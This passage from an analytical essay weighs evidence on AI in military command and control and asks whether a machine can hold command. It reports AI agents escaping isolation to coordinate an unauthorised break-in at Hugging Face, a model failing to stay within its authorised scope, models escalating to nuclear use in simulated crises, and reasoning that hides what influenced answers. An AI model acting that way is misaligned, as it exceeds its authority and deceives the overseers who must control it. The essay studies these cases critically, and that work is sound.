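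These results contradict the prediction that machines would be exhaustive, but they do not show that human staffs do better, because no humans wrote briefs for comparison. The word limit may have caused some omissions, though the models had the same main weaknesses in briefs that stayed under it. Grading is also partly subjective. Four planners who graded the same sample had an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

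Weist and Kepley (2026), in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, compared AI with people in a small trial at the US Army's staff college. Fourteen students took about five hours (70 person-hours) to produce a mission analysis, while two others using AI agents took two hours (4 person-hours). Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief 60 per cent equivalent to the students' brief, or 90 per cent excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI brief also lacked risk assessments, which they attribute to gaps in the instructions. Their scale defines 100 per cent as an exact match with the students' work, so an AI brief would score lower for any difference, even an improvement.

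### Whether people and machines do better together

The Army researchers behind *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* want human-AI partnerships that make better decisions than either people or AI alone. This is harder than helping people improve. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), using the measure

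g = (C − B) / s,

where C is the average performance of people working with AI, B is the average of whichever did better alone, and s is the standard deviation. The average g was −0.23, so the combinations did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. They did do better than people without AI (g = 0.64).

When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI helped (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse (g = −0.54). For example, people identified birds correctly in 81 per cent of pictures and an AI in 73 per cent, but together they got 90 per cent right. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who were worse than the AI at spotting fakes were presumably also bad at judging when to overrule it.

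The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly predate current language models, but newer evidence is consistent with their findings. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people to assess medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in under 35 per cent, no better than a control group. Users often gave the models too little information or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the models' answers.

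This is a warning for anyone who wants to pair the best DASH 3 tool with an average staff officer, but it does not mean that the officer should stop checking. Suppose the tool produces 100 options, 97 of them usable, and the officer correctly judges 90 per cent of both the usable and the unusable ones. The officer will accept about 87 usable options and, on average, 0.3 unusable ones. The check rejects about ten usable options, but 99.7 per cent of those accepted are usable, up from 97 per cent without it. This helps a headquarters that needs one sound plan but hurts one that needs as many plans as possible.

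People check less well if they see the machine's answer first. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a planning system based on GPT-4o for a solution. The plan ignored limits on resources, which the players noticed after half an hour. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. An easy precaution would be to have people write their own plan before they see the machine's.

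### Stating intent and handling a crisis

Kott and Alberts were partly right that people would struggle to tell machines what they want. The Army brigade's planner could speak normally and leave the format to the software. But a machine that accepts a vague instruction has to guess what the person left out. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still describes conveying intent to machines across a distributed team as a major scientific hurdle. The Army's experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, lets leaders sketch on a shared map to clarify their meaning.

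Evidence on how machines choose the intent comes mainly from simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. They tested five models from 2023 or earlier in three scenarios. All five models escalated the conflicts, often unpredictably, and on rare occasions some launched nuclear weapons.

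That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they differed on many individual actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. A model that responds so little to the character it is given would be a poor stand-in for a particular commander or opponent.

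The concern persists with newer models. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

It is hard to infer from these games how models would act in a real crisis, because the models may treat the games as fiction and the rules can reward escalation. OpenAI and its competitors have also released stronger models since Payne's games, so a headquarters might no longer use the ones tested. Still, all three studies suggest that a machine's choice of purpose and risk depends on details that a commander might not think important, such as how a scenario is worded or whether there is a deadline.

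### Keeping to goals and limits

Language models have been less reliable at keeping to limits than Kott and Alberts expected. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a second-hand account of a developer's own tests, and it does not include how often the problem occurred. But the report is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model.

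A machine can pursue its goal and still break its limits. For example, a computer told to keep a fire off the village road without lighting backfires could light one to protect the road. In MA-Bench, models did better at listing constraints than at any other step of the analysis, but they only had to write the constraints down, so the test didn't show whether they would obey them.

### Changing course

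There have been fewer useful tests of control than of sensemaking, because most trials end once there is a plan. To test control, researchers would have to let a plan go wrong and measure how soon the machine detected the problem, whether it made a suitable change, and whether it left decisions about intent to command.

Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later DASH trial came closer to this by changing the rules of engagement while the participants were working, but gives no figures on how people or machines handled the change. In the brigade's exercise, AI tools updated timelines and orders whenever the staff refined the plan. This makes it less work to change course, but people still had to decide that a change was necessary. In the War College game, players had trouble letting go of a plan because a machine had proposed it, which suggests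 that machines can also make adjustment slower.

### Persuading, coordinating and explaining

The prediction that machines would deal poorly with people has proved the least accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuasion is only part of negotiation. Two crews bargaining over a fuel truck must also make concessions and keep their promises, while a donor doesn't depend on the canvasser for either.

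Trust in the machines has varied widely. In a test some years ago, according to The War Zone, a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. An officer in DASH 3 told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools as "a good foundation". The War College player trusted the machine even after his team had found the flaw in its plan. Too much trust can be just as harmful as the lack of trust that worried Kott and Alberts.

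Machines can also coordinate with each other on a large scale, as Kott and Alberts expected. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. This resembles self-synchronisation, except that nobody with the right to set the agents' purpose had approved what they did. An organisation that uses many agents therefore has to monitor what they send each other as well as what they report to people.

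Kott and Alberts expected machines to have trouble explaining their reasoning convincingly. Language models now write fluent explanations, but these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

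A fire computer might likewise recommend the ridge because the chief had seemed to favour it, but give only the wind as its reason. The chief could check the wind and find nothing wrong. The two models Chen and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. Until there is evidence for a particular system, it is safer to check its recommendation against independent information than to rely on its explanation.

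### From trials to field use

Very little public evidence comes from combat. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports the view of Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, on a machine-learning tool used in an American operation. Anyone estimating how many aircraft the tool saved would have to work out how many would have been lost without it.

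Results from trials may not apply in the field either. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the practices depend on assumptions that AI agents weaken, for instance that the system in use is the same as the one that was tested. An agent that remembers earlier tasks can behave differently a week later, even if nobody has changed its software. Richard and colleagues think tests can still support narrow claims, such as that a system works within a defined set of missions, if testing methods mature and monitoring continues after the system enters service.

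| Function | Expectation in 2017 | Present evidence | Kind and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command: goals and limits | Machines keep to what people have stated | A new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Press report of a developer's internal tests; no rates |
| Command: intent | People struggle to state it precisely enough | Machines can draft orders from speech; in simulated crises they often escalate | One exercise; simulations, mostly with old models |
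| Control | Machines adjust quickly and without attachment to earlier decisions | Orders are quicker to update; little is known about how machines correct a failing plan | Weak: one exercise and a trial without published figures |
| Situation monitoring | Machines handle large volumes of data | A brigade processed 25,000 reports in ten days | One exercise; no error rate |
| Sensemaking: options | Machines search widely and without bias | Many more options, much faster; the usable share varies by tool | Good for speed, weaker for quality: simulations run by the Air Force |
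| Sensemaking: analysis | Machines consider every relevant detail | The best of 20 models got 62% of items right | Fairly good for recent models; no human comparison |
| Sensemaking: explanation | Machines explain themselves poorly | Explanations are fluent but often omit what influenced the answer | Controlled experiment by a developer; models from early 2025 |
| Execution | Machines coordinate poorly with people, better with each other | Machines out-persuade experts; hundreds of agents coordinated without permission | Civilian experiments and one investigated incident; little on joint work with people |

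## Whether a machine can hold command

Suppose engineers overcame all these weaknesses and built a computer that chose sensible purposes and weighed risks as well as any fire chief. The functional definition would allow a fire service to put it in command. If command consists only of setting intent, roles, rules and resources, a computer that does these things is performing command. The need for decision rights would not rule it out either, since a machine can hold them.

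Alberts and Hayes did not specify who commands in their definition, mainly so that it would cover committees and coalitions. It also covers machines, and anyone who wants to exclude them has to add a condition.

### "Only humans command"

In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who worked at a Canadian defence laboratory, define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". They define control as everything that command sets up to make this possible and to manage risk, including equipment, rules of engagement, standing procedures and even the chain of command.

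Control in this sense deals with problems people have already solved, and command deals with the rest. Pigeau and McCann illustrate the difference with a work-to-rule, in which employees do only what the rules require. Production slows because the firm had relied on its workers to solve many small problems that no rule covers. The workers are as creative as before but no longer want to use their creativity for the firm. Command therefore requires will as well as creativity.

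Command does not depend on rank. A soldier who has lost contact with everyone else can still command, even with nobody to give orders to, while an officer who passes on an order unchanged is only controlling. By the same reasoning, a general who approves whatever a computer proposes is not commanding, even if only humans can command.

Pigeau and McCann also describe command in terms of competency, authority and responsibility, and argue that the three should be in balance. Responsibility includes being answerable to others and feeling a personal obligation. A commander with far more authority than responsibility is dangerous, and one with the opposite imbalance is ineffective. This need for balance provides the strongest case against machine commanders. A machine might be extremely competent, and an army could give it any amount of authority, but it would have no responsibility to match.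 More competency would not correct the imbalance, and more authority would make it worse.

The appeal to creativity and will is weaker. Pigeau and McCann call "only humans command" an assumption, and they include "human" in their definition of command, so their conclusion follows no matter what machines can do. People can also test creativity. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing a move in one game that commentators first took for a mistake.

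Pigeau and McCann describe will as reaching one's own decision and acting on it despite opposition. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also persistent, but that did not make them fit to command. A machine with a stronger will of its own would be less suitable for command unless somebody could answer for what it did, so the case against machine commanders depends mostly on responsibility.

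### The responsibility argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever holds command must be responsible for how they use it.
2. Responsibility requires someone whom others can hold to account.
3. Nobody can hold a machine to account.

It follows that a machine cannot hold command.

One objection to the first premise is that people sometimes perform command without being responsible. Kate Devitt's 2023 paper on directives prepared in advance, *Meaningful human command*, lists the usual conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act as one intends. Suppose an officer has broken down under stress and no longer knows what he ought to do. If he orders a company to hold a bridge and it obeys, he has still set a purpose, but no army would want to leave him in his post. The premise is therefore a reasonable standard for who should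 hold command, even though it is wrong about who can perform it.

The objection to the second premise is that a person can answer for a decision that someone else makes. A ship's captain answers for what the crew does while the captain is asleep. Adam Hepworth and three colleagues make a similar point about machines in a 2026 chapter whose main title is also *Meaningful human command*. They argue that autonomous weapons do not create an "accountability gap", because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of these weapons.

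There may always be a chain, but the people in it may not meet Devitt's conditions. The fire chief needed 40 minutes to override the computer but had only 30, and so could do nothing about its mistake. Devitt similarly argues that commanders who approve a machine's future actions on partial information are not truly making the decision. Holding these people accountable would give the public somebody to blame, but it would not provide a way to prevent the next failure.

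The third premise is plausible for present machines, but it may not hold for every possible one. One could object that people can switch a machine off, retrain it or withdraw its authority, and that the law already holds companies liable although they have no feelings. But a company has money to lose and directors who must answer questions, while fining a computer would achieve nothing. Under an Australian proposal that Devitt cites, if a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the company that made the software would be liable. Devitt also notes that some philosophers leave open whether a sentient machine could be morally responsible.

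The argument gives a good reason to have a person answer for any command that a machine performs, and to make sure that person has the knowledge, time and power to prevent mistakes. It does not prove that machines cannot perform command.

### Drafting and adopting intent

One compromise is to let a machine draft the intent but require a person to adopt it. The machine might propose that the crews hold the village road until evening and let the plantation burn. The proposal becomes the intent only when the fire chief accepts it. Staff officers have long drafted orders for commanders to approve.

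A chief's signature on a draft is weak evidence that the chief has adopted its intent. Pigeau and McCann hold that people who receive an order exercise command only if they interpret it and change it to suit the situation. That standard seems too strict for a draft, since a chief might think hard about it and find nothing to change. A better test would be to take the draft away and ask the chief to state the purpose, the risk and what would justify changing course.

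### From human control to human command

In a second compromise, humans command and machines control within limits. Hepworth and colleagues call this "human command, AI-supported control". They want it to replace "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene.

Hepworth and colleagues would apply mission command to machines in much the same way as to people, for several reasons. An enemy can jam the radio link that direct oversight depends on. Waiting for a person also wastes the speed that makes autonomous machines attractive to armies. And armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates whom nobody can watch all the time.

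*The Five Functions of Command and Control* bases its view of whether a machine can hold command partly on which principles of mission command apply to machines. It revises the answers Robert Bunker gave to that second question in a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
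| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust does not apply because a machine does not trust its commander, though the commander can have confidence in the machine. The other answers are more doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues revised them in light of a fictional mission they wrote themselves, in which the machine does well. They also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of shared understanding. A machine can calculate the chance that the enemy will see it, but that is different from accepting the risk. In the story, the commander accepts the risk by comparing three routes and choosing one.

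Under "human command", machines would also do some of the commanding, below the humans. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine divide up its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. Under the functional definition, assigning roles is command, even at a low level. Humans would still decide the overall purpose and limits.

### Instructions given in advance

Devitt proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before a mission, the commander works through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations slow down fast operations, such as defending against a cyber attack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people can follow and judge each decision.

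The commander then signs a directive that covers, among other things:

- the kinds of mission it authorises, and the conditions for them;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which of the machine's functions;
- what the machine must record for later review.

The machine can choose only among the authorised actions, so people exercise command before the mission, while they still have time to think.

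Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. Studies have often found no link between advance care directives and the outcomes that matter to patients, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. In war, an enemy may also look for situations that the directive omits. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. That may work for robots searching a collapsed mine for survivors, one of her examples, but would be harder for a long mission among civilians.

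### A machine that has lost contact

The story by Hepworth and colleagues contains a good test of these positions. A driverless vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to use a partly covered route and to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns.

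If the journey takes an hour, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour adds 4.2 minutes. If the vehicle could regain contact by driving back for 2 minutes, then driving back, waiting 1 minute for an answer and returning to the tree would take 5 minutes, more than the detour would add.

Now suppose the vehicle, still out of contact, comes across two more wounded soldiers. It has room for them, but they would need ten minutes to climb aboard, and the first soldier might die because of the delay. The vehicle's orders mention only the first soldier, so this choice concerns the purpose of the journey as well as the route.

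| Position | May it take the detour? | May it wait for the two soldiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional definition alone | Yes, if it has been granted that decision right | Yes, if its decision rights include changing the intent |
| Only humans command | Only if an existing procedure covers it | Only if an existing procedure covers it |
| Machines draft, humans adopt | Yes, if the adopted intent leaves the route to it | No, it can only recommend this |
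| Humans command, machines control | Yes, if it may adjust the limit | No |
| Advance control directive | Yes, if the directive covers it | Yes, if the directive covers it |

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a good example of initiative, but the commander's order does not make clear whether the vehicle must only notify the commander or also wait for a reply. If notifying is enough, the vehicle did its best to comply. If it had to wait, it broke its limit, and the approval came too late to authorise the decision. Hepworth and colleagues also write that the vehicle exceeded the commander's risk threshold, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a machine's initiative stays within limits.

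The reason for adding a seemingly harmless 1.2 minutes, that the detour served the intent, could also justify adding 40. The commander could prevent this by setting a second limit that applies when contact is lost. For example, the vehicle could add up to 10 per cent on its own authority, but beyond that it would have to hide and keep trying to call. This would in effect be a small control directive given in advance, so the two approaches are more similar in practice than they look.

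The two wounded soldiers are harder to plan for. In Pigeau and McCann's view, a human driver could decide to wait and would have to answer for it, while a machine without a suitable procedure would have to drive on. Devitt raises a similar problem about an autonomous vessel that could help a stranded ship but would reveal its own position. She holds commanders responsible for what their machines do or fail to do. A commander who sends a vehicle out alone should at least decide what it does when its orders don't cover a situation, even if the decision is that it drives on.

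### Official rules

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary, designers must allow people to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

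The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out. The commentary says the crucial human judgement comes in authorising force, before anyone deploys the weapon. Of the five functions, that judgement belongs mainly to command. Afterwards the weapon may monitor the area, choose a target (sensemaking) and attack it (execution). Human intent remains a standard for judging the result. The directive's original version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, counts damage as unintended if, among other things, it goes beyond the commander's intent.

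The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. One of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early October.

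Congress may also put the requirement into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This is stronger than requiring that weapons be designed to allow such judgement. The draft also calls for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

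NATO doctrine ties command to a human commander and uses the phrase "creativity and will", as do Pigeau and McCann. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists responsibility and accountability as one of its principles. The strategy requires clear human responsibility and the ability for people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

| Rule | What it reserves for humans |
|---|---|
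| Directive 3000.09 | No whole function; weapons must allow human judgement over the use of force, which people can exercise through command |
| Draft Senate bill | No whole function; people must exercise that judgement and keep ultimate responsibility |
| NATO doctrine | Command |
| NATO's AI strategy | No whole function; people must be responsible for a system and able to stop it, which is part of control |

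Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people, and for effective human supervision of other autonomous weapons, with time to intervene. These rules would reserve for humans more of the control function, as well as the decision to attack a person, which is part of sensemaking.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. It would cover a machine that chooses whom to shoot, but not an unarmed vehicle that has to choose which wounded soldiers to take to hospital.
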